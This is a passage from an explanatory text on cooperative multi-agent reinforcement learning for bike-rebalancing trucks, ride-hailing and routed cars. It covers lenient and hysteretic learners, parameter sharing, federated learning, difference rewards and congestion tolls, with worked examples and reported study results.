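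A convention, such as "truck 1 takes the harbour", solves the problem without learning, as priority rules do for cars at a junction. Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, lets agents form a convention by themselves. An agent changes its chosen action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. The trucks receive the same reward, so their first good day raises both trucks' estimates at once, and they keep that joint plan even if they later find another just as good.

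### The truck that stays in the depot

A team reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose truck 1 saves five rentals a day on its own, and truck 2 receives the same reward of 5 for staying in the depot. If truck 2 went out, the right deliveries would raise the total to 8, but the wrong ones would take bikes that truck 1 was about to collect and lower the total to 2. An untrained truck 2 that gets its deliveries right one time in four averages 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, which is less than 5, so it may learn to stay in the depot before it learns to deliver.

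*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Report on Challenges and Approaches* (2018) calls this the "lazy agent" problem and credits the term to Sunehag and colleagues. The inactive agent stops exploring because its attempts would disturb a teammate that already does well. This problem is not among Matignon and colleagues' five causes and has more to do with credit assignment, because truck 2 is rewarded for truck 1's work. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns of the same effect when agents jointly testing an automated vehicle all receive the same reward.

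Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, looked for inactive agents by estimating whether each agent's observations had a causal link to the team reward. Penalising agents without such a link improved the team's results and the agents' individual skills.

Agents that share a reward do not always become inactive. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models with one collective reward, cites earlier results from games. In StarCraft, independent PPO with a shared network and only a team reward matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution. In hide-and-seek, agents trained in a similar way learned to divide the work. These games differ from vehicle fleets, but the results are a reason to try a plain team reward before adding anything more complicated.

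### Learning to overlook bad outcomes

In the climbing game, truck 1 lowers its estimate of plan 1's value because truck 2's choices don't match that plan. Three kinds of learner are designed to avoid this by giving less weight to results that are worse than expected. All three start from the standard Q-learning error δ, which is the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) minus the old estimate Q(s, a).

An optimistic learner, such as distributed Q-learning, never lowers an estimate:

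Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

A hysteretic learner lowers its estimates, but more slowly than it raises them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q(s, a) + βδ if δ < 0, with β < α

A lenient learner starts out forgiving and becomes stricter. It makes the ordinary update when δ ≥ 0. When δ < 0, Wei and Luke's version ignores the result with probability

exp( −1 / (θT(s, a)) )

Here θ sets how lenient the agent is overall, and T is a temperature that falls as the agent repeats the action. In single-state games, T starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% with each use. With θ = 1, the agent ignores 98% of disappointing results at first, 61% after about 640 uses and 14% after about 920.

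In the climbing game, where payoffs are fixed, optimistic learning gives truck 1 estimates of 11, 7 and 5 for the three plans, and truck 2 estimates of 11, 7 and 6. Both trucks choose plan 1 and earn 11.

For a hysteretic truck with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 and a partner that chooses at random, the estimate q for plan 1 levels off where upward and downward corrections balance:

0.1(11 − q) = 0.01[(30 + q) + q]

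This gives q ≈ 6.7. For truck 1, the same calculation gives estimates of 4.8 for plan 2 and 4.2 for plan 3; for truck 2, it gives 3.3 and 5.4. Plan 1 now has the highest estimate for both trucks, even though its true average with a random partner is still −6.3.

This optimism can lead to a worse choice when demand is random. Suppose plan 2 serves a concert hall, and two trucks that both follow it gain 14 rentals on concert days and none on other days, with equal probability. The average is still 7. An optimistic truck values plan 2 at 14, so it prefers that plan to the one that reliably gains 11. If a hysteretic pair settles on plan 2, its estimate hovers around 12.7, which is also above 11, so the pair stays with plan 2.

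Wei and Luke ran each type of learner 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game, tuning the settings for each version. The table shows the share of runs in which the pair of agents learned the best joint plan.

| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Random payoff when both choose plan 2 | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic (distributed Q-learning) | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
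| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

Matignon and colleagues found a similar pattern but different rates. With one random payoff, optimistic learners succeeded in 7% of runs and hysteretic learners in 82%. With all payoffs random, hysteretic learners never succeeded. Lenient learning looks the most robust, but it is slow. Wei and Luke also found that it performs badly if the initial estimates are too high. A lenient agent then ignores nearly every real reward because it falls below the agent's estimate.

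A learner's success also depends on its partner's algorithm. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an optimistic one in the fixed climbing game, the pair found the best plan in 9,933 of 10,000 runs. The lenient learner and a plain Q-learner found it in only 27 runs, and the lenient learner and a hysteretic learner in 7. The partners had default settings, so better tuning might have helped. A single operator can give all its trucks the same algorithm, but cars from several manufacturers may be much more like the mismatched pairs.

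More agents also make random rewards harder to handle. In Matignon and colleagues' game for larger teams, plain and hysteretic learners both succeeded in 98% of runs with three agents and random rewards. With four agents, plain learners succeeded in 6% of runs and hysteretic learners in 14%. But total fleet size may matter less than the number of vehicles that affect one another. Plain Q-learning made substantial progress on a simulated surface of 270 small actuators that push an object, where at most 16 actuators interacted at any moment.

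### From small games to vehicles

The success rates in the climbing game come from two agents making one choice at a time. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the same payoffs into a grid world where two firefighters controlled by neural networks move around, choose equipment and put out a fire. Hysteretic and lenient learners mostly found good joint plans if they could see each other while making the decisive choice, but settled on poor ones if they could not. For a bike operator, this suggests showing each truck where the others are heading before it commits to a destination.

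Palmer and colleagues' own remedy is to discard episodes whose total reward falls outside a range learned from well-coordinated episodes. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent optimistic method, which samples several possible next states and learns from the one with the highest value.

Overlooking bad outcomes is riskier when those outcomes include collisions. Matignon and colleagues tested pairs of predators that had to catch prey together and received a penalty for colliding or attacking without support. Late in training, hysteretic pairs made about 40 captures per trial and optimistic pairs about 25, both more than plain Q-learners. But over the last 1,000 trials, hysteretic pairs incurred 3,333 penalties and optimistic pairs 6,109, compared with 2,325 for plain Q-learners.

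*A Hysteretic Q-learning Coordination Framework for Emerging Mobility Systems in Smart Cities* (Chalaki and Malikopoulos, 2020) applied hysteretic learning to simulated automated vehicles at a crossing without signals. Each vehicle chose its acceleration from its own position and speed and those of nearby traffic, with a penalty of 100 for unsafe conflicts. With a learning rate of 0.1 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.01 for worse ones, an outcome 100 worse than expected would lower an estimate by 1 instead of 10. The smaller reduction keeps another vehicle's mistake from sharply lowering the estimated value of a good manoeuvre, but it also slows learning about real danger. Chalaki and Malikopoulos added a first-in, first-out rule for entering the crossing, so the vehicles did not have to learn who goes first. They compared their framework with a classical optimal-control method, which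 does not isolate the benefit of the second learning rate.

Other vehicle studies have found poor equilibria with different causes. In the 22-driver network, learners drifted towards the slower of two equilibria, but they had selfish rewards and the human drivers were also adapting. Shou and Di (2020) argue in *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that ride-hailing drivers who learn for themselves will probably reach a poor equilibrium because they compete for the same busy areas. In their simulation, adjusting the service charge improved the platform's objective by 8.4%. Leniency would not have fixed that problem, since a driver can estimate the value of a busy area correctly and still gain by crowding into it.

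## Sharing one policy or one pool of experience across a fleet

An operator with fifty trucks can train fifty networks, each on one truck's experience, or a single network on the experience of all fifty. The second option is called parameter sharing, and it developed from the shared policies that helped Tan's hunters learn faster. Partial forms of sharing also exist, and they differ in what the agents exchange.

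| Form of sharing | Networks | What passes between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameter sharing | One for the whole fleet | All agents' experience updates the same weights |
| Shared body, separate heads | Common early layers, with an output layer for each agent or group | All experience updates the common layers, but each output layer learns only from its own agents |
| Pooled experience | One per agent | Records of observations, actions and rewards |
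| Transfer | One for the trained agent and one for the new agent | Weights or records, in one direction |
| Federated learning | One per vehicle or operator, combined at intervals | Weights, but no raw trip data |

With full sharing, a policy-gradient update adds up the contributions of all agents:

θ ← θ + α Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Each vehicle then carries a copy of the shared network and acts on its own observation oᵢ. One simulated day with fifty trucks yields fifty truck-days of experience, and the network does not grow with the fleet. Sharing matters in large teams. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) ran tests with up to 200 agents and found it infeasible to train a separate network for each of the 200.

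### Two trucks, two stations and one policy

Suppose the harbour and museum stations each need one truck, and two trucks receive the same state as input. If both run the same deterministic policy, they will always drive to the same station, a problem called action homogenisation. More training cannot fix this, because no setting of the shared weights would send the trucks to different stations.

A random policy does better. If it sends a truck to the museum with probability p, and each truck draws independently, the probability that they split up is

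p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance of covering both stations is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Even the best shared policy leaves one station without a truck half the time, while two separate policies could cover both every time. If n trucks must cover n stations, a shared random policy succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ at best, which is 22% for three trucks and 0.04% for ten.

In the earlier example, the trucks lost three rentals if both went to the harbour and five if both went to the museum. If a shared policy sends each truck to the museum with probability p, its expected reward is −3(1 − p)² − 5p². This is highest at p = 3/8, where the trucks lose 1.875 rentals on average. They would lose 3 by always going to the harbour together and none by splitting up.

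### Ways to break the tie

The simplest remedy is to add an identity number to each truck's observation. The same network can then learn to send truck 1 to the harbour and truck 2 to the museum.

In practice, a shared network may fail to learn such different roles. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues tested this in a game where agents had to move to landmarks of their own colour but could not observe that colour. An agent could in principle learn its colour from its identity number and its rewards. Agents with separate networks learned this easily, but a shared network that received the identity numbers did much worse with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours did not solve the problem, so the researchers concluded that the agents' updates were interfering with one another.

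*GradPS* traces part of this interference to neurons whose updates cancel out because agents push them in opposite directions, and it makes several clones of each such neuron. *HyperMARL* (2024) instead uses one shared network to generate different weights for each agent. On a 15-agent version of the colour game, it scored −190.8 (higher is better), compared with −228.2 for a shared network with identity inputs and −216.8 for separate networks, though the reported ranges overlap.

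Different starting positions can also separate the trucks. If each truck observes its own location, a shared policy of driving to the nearer station works when one truck starts by the harbour and the other by the museum, but fails when both start at the same depot. In that case, it helps if the trucks decide at different times, provided the second can see where the first is heading. The trucks in *Single- vs. Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bike Rebalancing* (2024) share a deep Q-network but decide at different times, so they seldom receive exactly the same input.

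Another option is to add noise, which Li and colleagues tested on simulated trucks in London. Noise makes identical trucks behave differently, but it does not by itself coordinate them. If each truck privately draws a new random number and feeds it to the shared policy, the chance of splitting up is still 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The trucks can exceed one half if they compare numbers, for example by sending the truck with the higher number to the harbour. Each truck can also keep the same number throughout training, so that the number serves as its identity.

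### Pooled experience with separate networks

Separate networks can learn different roles, but each normally learns only from its own vehicle's experience. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) introduced SEAC, an algorithm in which each agent has its own actor and critic but trains them on every agent's experience.

The other agents' records come from different policies, so they need reweighting, as stale records did in Foerster's method. When agent i learns from an action aₖ that agent k took after observing oₖ, the program multiplies the update by

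πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

SEAC needs only one ratio to weight each record, not a product of ratios for all the other agents. In the tests, most of these ratios stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents' policies were similar but not identical. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht attribute the differences to the networks' random starting weights and to a term that encourages each agent to explore.

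They compared SEAC with independent learners and with a single shared policy in a simulated warehouse. Four robots had to fetch requested shelves, and each earned a reward only when it delivered one. The table shows the average number of deliveries in 500 steps.

| Warehouse | Separate networks, own experience | One shared policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 11 cells | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| 10 × 20 cells | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

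The shared policy improved quickly but then levelled off. Robots learning independently improved more slowly at first and at different rates, so the first robot to succeed could take most of the requests, leaving the others few chances to learn. With SEAC, the robots improved together and could still develop different behaviour.

SEAC increased computing time by less than 3%, but the tests had at most four agents. In a fleet of a thousand cars, each car's network would have to process records from all thousand cars. The method also assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, and that one agent's experience is useful to the others.

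### Grouping agents before training

Selective parameter sharing (SePS), the method that Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues proposed, gives each group of similar agents its own network. It forms the groups before reinforcement learning begins:

1. All agents act at random, and the program records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder network turns each agent's identity number into a short code.
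3. A decoder network uses the code, together with the agent's observation and action, to predict the next observation and the reward.
4. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar codes, and each group then trains one policy.

The code is the decoder's only information about an agent's identity, so agents whose actions have similar effects and earn similar rewards end up with similar codes. In the tests, the groups matched the actual types of agent.

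| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with identity input | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game, 30 agents, five equal groups | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of two types | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft, 10 units of three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

The first row shows that sharing can hurt performance when agents have different goals. In the warehouse, separate networks did worst because each robot so rarely made a delivery that it had almost nothing to learn from. Sharing let the robots learn from each other's deliveries. In StarCraft, even one shared network without identity inputs beat separate networks. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units need to act alike, for instance by attacking the same opponent.

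SePS does not solve the two-station problem. Two identical trucks with the same reward would have similar codes and end up in the same group, even though they need to act differently. The researchers left that case to future work. The groups also stay fixed, so they may no longer fit if agents' roles diverge later in training.

### Regrouping during training

*DyPS* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lets agents change groups as they learn. One network summarises each agent's past states, actions and rewards, and another summarises the behaviour of each group's policy. At the start of every episode, a selection module uses these summaries to assign each agent to a policy. The module's reward is the total reward that all agents earn in the episode.

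Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the method on ride-hailing data from Chengdu, with one agent directing the cars in each zone. Four groups worked best, corresponding to zones with many cars and many orders, many cars and few orders, few cars and many orders, and few of both.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (Nooshi and He, 2025) took regrouping further with a method called HAG-PS. The test used 1,232,838 New York bike-sharing trips from January 2024 and divided central Manhattan into 106 zones. The agents are zone coordinators, not trucks. Each simulated day, a coordinator decides how many bikes to exchange with each of the four neighbouring zones. Its local reward rises with the share of requests served in its zone and falls with the number of bikes moved.

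HAG-PS has two levels of groups. Agents in a large group share the early layers of a network, and smaller groups within it have their own output layers. Each agent also has an identity vector, a short list of numbers that the program adjusts during training. The small groups change by a split and merge rule:

1. After each episode, a network turns every agent's recent states, actions and rewards into a code.
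2. For each small group, the program measures how far the members' codes lie, on average, from the group's mean code. If this spread exceeds a threshold and the group is large enough, the program splits the group in two. Both halves start with copies of the old output layers.
3. If the mean codes of two small groups in the same large group are close enough, the program merges them and keeps the output layers of the larger one.
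4. The program sets the time until the next regrouping from D, a running average of the spread within groups. With Nooshi and He's settings, the wait is 8e^(−3(D − 0.02)) episodes, rounded up.

The next regrouping comes after two episodes if D is 0.5 and after nine if D falls to zero, so groups can still change even when their members behave alike.

The next table compares the bike results with those from Chengdu. The bike column gives the percentage of requests served, and the other two columns give the total value of the orders served.

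| Method | Bikes, 106 zones | Cars, 36 zones | Cars, 100 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 51.2% | 230,680 | 519,200 |
| Full sharing | 43.8% | 250,940 | 542,500 |
| Full sharing with identity input | – | 260,590 | 556,320 |
| SePS | 64.8% | 257,690 | 545,300 |
| DyPS | 69.1% | 318,200 | 713,520 |
| HAG-PS | 77.2% | – | – |

Nooshi and He also removed parts of HAG-PS one at a time. Without the two levels of groups, the share of requests served fell by 4.0 percentage points, and without splitting and merging it fell by 2.1. Removing the identity vectors lowered it by only 0.3 points. Every reduced version still beat DyPS, so no single part accounts for the whole lead.

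Nooshi and He call their results preliminary. The results come from one month in one city, and the comparison does not include a simple rebalancing rule. Daily decisions also hide shortages within the day, since a zone may have enough bikes overall and still run out during the morning rush.

In the Chengdu experiments, most of the gain from DyPS seems to have come from having several policies to choose from, rather than from the summaries of behaviour. With 100 zones and a different learning algorithm, CoPO, the orders served were worth 633,410 with one shared network and 873,810 when DyPS was added. A version that assigned groups from identity numbers alone reached 849,260.

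Researchers are still looking for better ways to decide which agents should share. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adjusts sharing during training based on how differently the agents' policies behave. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hu, Pu and colleagues measure several kinds of difference between agents and adjust sharing accordingly.

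### When one shared policy works well

Full sharing was worse than no sharing for the Manhattan bikes, but for the Chengdu cars it was better, by 9% with 36 zones and 4% with 100. The agents were zones in both cases, so the type of agent does not explain the difference.

Different inputs might explain why the two studies' results differ. The early layers of HAG-PS receive the state of the whole city, which is the same for every zone. If the fully shared network in the bike test received only that state, every zone would have had the same policy, as in the two-truck example. On the other hand, HAG-PS itself performed only slightly worse without its identity vectors. The two studies also used different vehicles, rewards and simulators, and neither isolated the cause.

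Sharing is easier when the same rule suits every vehicle and each vehicle observes its own situation. Castagna and Dusparic (2021), in *Multi-Agent Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning-Based Ride-Sharing Systems*, gave 200 simulated cars in Manhattan copies of one policy. Each car observed its location, its free seats and the three closest requests it could serve. Two cars on different streets therefore saw different requests, and a rule such as "take the request with the shortest detour" could suit both. Self-play for driving, where copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation, also depends on each car observing its own surroundings.

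The training procedure also kept the cars from competing for the same requests. Ten vehicles trained one after another, each choosing from the requests that earlier vehicles had not served, and all ten updated the same model. When Castagna and Dusparic tested the copies on the morning peak, the fleet served 93% of requests. They did not compare this with 200 separate networks, so the result shows that sharing can work but not how much it helped. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes ride-sharing tests, also uses a single learning process for all vehicles' experience.

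### Transfer to new vehicles, shifts and cities

An existing policy copied to a new car may not suit a different shift or city. Castagna and Dusparic tested whether records from the morning peak could help cars learn the evening peak. They estimated how familiar each recorded situation was to the morning agent, discarded the least familiar ones, and trained the evening agent on 5,000 of the remaining records before it began to learn for itself.

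The fleet then served 79% of evening requests, compared with 76% for cars that learned only from the evening peak and 77% for cars that used the morning policy unchanged. The average distance per car fell from 87 to 82 kilometres, but the work was spread less evenly across the fleet. These figures come from one simulation run, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance. Earlier attempts with more records or other filters had crashed the simulator.

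Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to which records are useful. About 6,000 of the roughly 14,000 recorded steps came from very familiar situations with no request nearby, where a car had little to decide. More records are not always better either, since in a separate predator-and-prey game, 5,000 records helped a new agent more than 10,000 did. If the old and new tasks differ too much, the new agent can learn more slowly than it would from scratch, a problem called negative transfer.

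The benefit can also fade as the new agent gains experience. Xiao (2018), in *A Distributed Reinforcement Learning Solution With Knowledge Transfer Capability*, assigned an agent to each of three simulated bike stations. Every 100 episodes, the agents added their Q-value tables to a common store, which combined them into one table for later use. Agents that started with this knowledge kept all three stations within limits for a whole day 62.4% more often than agents without it, but still in only about 2% of episodes. Most of the improvement in reward came early in training. Demand was random and the network was tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence about a real bike system.

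In *Cross-city robotaxi dispatch in ride-hailing platforms via policy distillation*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) transferred dispatch policies between cities using distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. In simulations based on travel data from Chengdu, Beijing and Haikou, their method increased both revenue and the share of orders served.

### Learning across operators

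Competing operators could also learn from one another's trip records, but these contain customers' movements and business secrets. In federated learning, each operator trains a model on its own data and shares the model instead of the records.

In *Fed-LTD* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2022), ride-hailing platforms share both dispatch models and dispatch decisions. In experiments with Didi data, total revenue was 10.24% to 54.07% higher than when each platform dispatched alone. Some of that gain may come from coordinating the platforms' decisions, so it does not measure the value of shared learning by itself.

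The participants can also be individual vehicles. In *Scalable order dispatching through Federated Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2025) had each car learn locally and then averaged the cars' network parameters. In simulations, driver income was 9.17% higher and the share of orders served was 7.75% higher than with the methods they tested it against.

Averaging can bring back the two-station problem. Suppose each truck's policy has one parameter, w, and sends the truck to the museum with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Truck 1 has learned w = −4 and nearly always goes to the harbour, while truck 2 has learned w = 4 and nearly always goes to the museum. They go to different stations about 96% of the time. Averaging the parameters gives both trucks w = 0, so each chooses between the stations with equal probability, and they go to different stations only half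 the time. Keeping some parameters local to each truck would preserve the difference.

Operators can also coordinate without exchanging models. In *REALISM* (2025), several shared-vehicle operators each train their own agents, one for each region of the city. The reward is trip revenue minus the cost of moving vehicles, plus a score from the city regulator that gives each operator a reason to consider more than its own revenue.

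## Rewards that reflect each vehicle's effect on the rest

In the two-order example from Lin and colleagues, both cars pursue the order worth 100, because half of 100 is more than the 10 either could earn by staying. Each car already estimates its reward correctly, so recovering the lost 10 requires changing the reward rather than training longer.

A difference reward gives each agent the amount that its presence adds to the team result G:

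Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Suppose car 2 goes to the large order. If car 1 follows, the fleet earns 100, the same as it would without car 1, so car 1's difference reward is 0. If car 1 stays for the small order, the fleet earns 110 and car 1's difference reward is 10, so car 1 stays.

| What the cars do | Fleet revenue | Averaged revenue per car | Difference reward per car |
|---|---|---|---|
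| Both go to the large order | 100 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| One goes to each order | 110 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 |
| Both stay for the small order | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

The two kinds of reward are the same when the cars split up. They differ when the cars crowd together, because averaged revenue still gives each car 50 for an order that either could have served alone.

Another version compares the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent. If the default is to go to the large order, car 1 gets 110 − 100 = 10 for staying and 0 for going, so it still chooses to stay. Neither version determines which car should take which order. Two cars that learn at the same time could still swap places, like the trucks at the harbour and the museum.

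### Local, team and difference rewards

*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) names two aims behind difference rewards: factoredness, meaning that the agent's reward agrees with the team's goal, and learnability, meaning that other agents' actions have little influence on the reward. Factoredness follows from the formula because the result without agent i does not depend on what agent i does. If only agent i changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team result.

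Local rewards can increase for one agent without helping the group. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of agents that collect waste and are each rewarded for the items they bring to the bin. An agent could learn to steal items from the others. With a team reward, it would gain nothing by stealing, but an agent that contributed little would still be rewarded for the others' work.

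A team reward also works in the two-order example, since 110 is more than 100. Its main weakness is noise, which grows with the fleet. If the daily revenues of 1,000 cars vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10, the fleet's daily revenue has a standard deviation of 10 × √1,000, or about 316. If one car's choice adds 10 to the total, averaging over about 1,000 days reduces the noise to the size of that effect. A difference reward removes most of the noise, because the revenue of cars that car i does not affect is the same in both terms and cancels out.

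| Reward | Noise from other vehicles | Cost | Agreement with the fleet's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Low to moderate | One measurement per vehicle | Often poor when vehicles compete |
| Team | High in a large fleet | One measurement for the fleet | Exact |
| Difference | Low if each vehicle affects few others | A second result for each vehicle, without it | Exact, if that result is exact |

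The result without car i is hard to determine because the fleet never drove that day without it. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that agents can learn from an estimate when nobody can calculate the result directly. A critic network can provide this estimate. In simple congestion models, a formula is enough because a car affects only the road it takes, so the terms for all other roads cancel.

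Difference rewards leave some coordination problems unsolved. In the climbing game, the result without truck 1 depends only on truck 2's plan. Subtracting that result lowers the average value of each of truck 1's plans by the same amount, so plan 3 still looks best when truck 2 chooses its plan at random.

*Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (2020) describes a similar difficulty at a road bottleneck. Once the bottleneck is congested, traffic recovers only if the inflow drops for a while. One vehicle holding back has a negligible effect, so its difference reward would also be close to zero. The effect of entering the bottleneck also takes 20 or more time steps to show up in the reward, so a comparison over a single step would miss it.

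### A toll on the short road

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a similar correction for traffic. Each driver would pay a toll equal to the trip's marginal cost, which is the delay it causes everyone else.

In the earlier two-road example, the long road always takes 20 minutes, and the short road takes n/5 minutes when n cars use it. If each car chooses for itself, all 100 take the short road, but total travel time is lowest when 50 take each road.

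With 50 cars on the short road, each adds 0.2 minutes to the trips of the other 49, or 9.8 minutes in total. Adding a toll worth 9.8 minutes to the 10-minute trip gives 19.8 minutes, just below the 20 minutes of the long road. A 51st car would face a 10.2-minute trip and a toll worth 10 minutes, for a total of 20.2, so it stays on the long road and traffic remains at the system optimum.

A learning vehicle doesn't have to pay money. The training program can subtract the delay from its reward, with a weight β:

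reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

The table shows where the 100 cars settle for different weights, assuming that a driver takes the short road when both roads give the same reward.

| β | Cars on the short road | Minutes on the short road | Total minutes, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 18.2 | 1,836 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 13.4 | 1,558 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 1,500 |
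| 2 | 34 | 6.8 | 1,551 |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 1,718 |

The total is lowest at β = 1. With larger weights, too many drivers avoid the short road to spare the others.

### Selfish and social routing in Ingolstadt

The Ingolstadt study by Psarou and colleagues used this reward on a real street network with 1,035 vehicles and 306 pairs of origins and destinations. Each vehicle had four possible routes. After 300 simulated days of human learning, automated vehicles replaced 40% of the drivers and trained for 10,000 days as independent learners using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

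To measure the delay that an automated vehicle causes, the program repeats each day without it:

1. It simulates the day with every vehicle and records all travel times.
2. It removes one automated vehicle and simulates the day again, with the same routes and departure times for all the others.
3. It adds up how much longer the other vehicles, human and automated, took when the removed vehicle was present.
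4. It does the same for every other automated vehicle, then updates the policies.

With selfish rewards (β = 0), human drivers were 1.66% slower than before the automated vehicles arrived, while the automated vehicles were 3.74% faster than the drivers they had replaced. With β = 0.1, human drivers were 1.06% slower and automated vehicles 3.79% faster. Overall travel times improved by 0.88%, compared with 0.50% under selfish rewards.

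The social reward therefore removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. This improvement, 0.6 percentage points, is about three times the spread between repeated runs. The automated vehicles' extra gain of 0.05 points is much smaller than their spread of about 0.7 points, so it is safer to conclude that the social reward did not slow them down than that it made them faster. Psarou and colleagues found the same pattern in Provins, a network with 523 vehicles, and with other shares of automated vehicles.

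The repeated simulations add up to 4.14 million extra runs when about 414 automated vehicles train for 10,000 days. To reduce this computation, Psarou and colleagues tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose route choices mattered most. They ranked the vehicles by simulating 800,000 varied combinations of routes and calculating the average total travel time for each route a vehicle could take. Vehicles whose averages differed most between routes ranked highest.

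In the next table, a plus sign means faster than before the automated vehicles arrived. The last column includes the 800,000 runs for methods that required a ranking.

| Automated vehicles with the social reward | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | All vehicles | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% | 0 |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% | 4.14 million |
| Top 50% | −1.17% | +3.78% | +0.81% | 2.87 million |
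| Top 40% | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% | 2.46 million |
| Top 10% | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% | 1.22 million |
| Random 10% | −1.60% | +3.75% | +0.54% | 0.42 million |

Rewarding the top 40% kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and needed about 40% fewer simulations. The ranking itself is harder to justify. It tripled the number of simulations, and rewarding the top 10% helped human drivers only 0.1 points more than rewarding a random 10%, a difference within the spread between runs.

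The selective version also divides the gains unevenly. When only the top 10% had the social reward, those vehicles were 0.18% slower than before, while the selfish automated vehicles were 4.21% faster. Owners of vehicles with the social reward would have a reason to switch it off.

### Why a larger weight made traffic slower

At β = 1, the social reward is exactly the difference reward for total travel time. Removing a vehicle from the simulation takes its own travel time out of the total, along with the delay it causes to others. Its effect on the total is therefore

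(total with vehicle i) − (total without vehicle i) = own travel time + delay caused to others

The reward at β = 1 is the negative of this amount. If the aim is to reduce total travel time, β = 1 should in theory be the best weight, as it is on the two roads.

The results in Ingolstadt got worse well before that. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 points, but worsened it by 1.3 points for automated vehicles and 0.5 points for traffic as a whole. Total travel time was also worse at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins. Giving too much weight to the effect on others cannot explain this by itself, since none of these values of β is above 1.

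One possible cause is that the social reward creates additional equilibria. Suppose vehicle 1 needs 10 minutes on road A and 12 on road B, while vehicle 2 needs 12 on A and 10 on B. Sharing a road adds 1.5 minutes to each trip. If both vehicles start on their slower roads, a selfish vehicle 1 moves to A, where its trip takes 11.5 minutes instead of 12. Vehicle 2 then moves to B, and both trips take 10 minutes. With the social reward, moving to A shortens vehicle 1's trip by 0.5 minutes but lengthens vehicle 2's by 1.5, so vehicle 1 moves only if 1.5β is less than 0.5. When β is above 1/3, neither vehicle moves first, and both trips still take 12 minutes.

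Theoretical work on tolls has found the same problem. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that when traffic consists of individual vehicles, marginal-cost tolls make the best plan an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than it would be without tolls. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) contrasts this with traffic modelled as a continuous flow, where each driver's effect is vanishingly small and the same tolls lead to the optimum. The tolls also become optimal on a fixed network as the number of vehicles grows, but 1,035 vehicles on 1,426 road links may be far from that limit.

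Noise is another possible cause. The delay term sums changes in more than a thousand travel times, and removing one car can affect these times by changing which vehicle reaches a junction first. Doubling β doubles the noise from this term. It also makes the policy updates larger, unless the training program rescales the rewards.

An earlier study by Psarou and colleagues, on the network with 22 drivers and two routes, limited such extremes by passing each vehicle's delay in seconds through the tanh function. This function levels off at 1, so delays of 9.6 and 21 seconds both counted as about 1. Weights of up to 200 worked well in that study. When the reward included the delay to all drivers, automated vehicles averaged 58 to 59 seconds after training, compared with 62 to 66 with selfish rewards, and human drivers averaged 51 to 52 seconds instead of 64 to 70.

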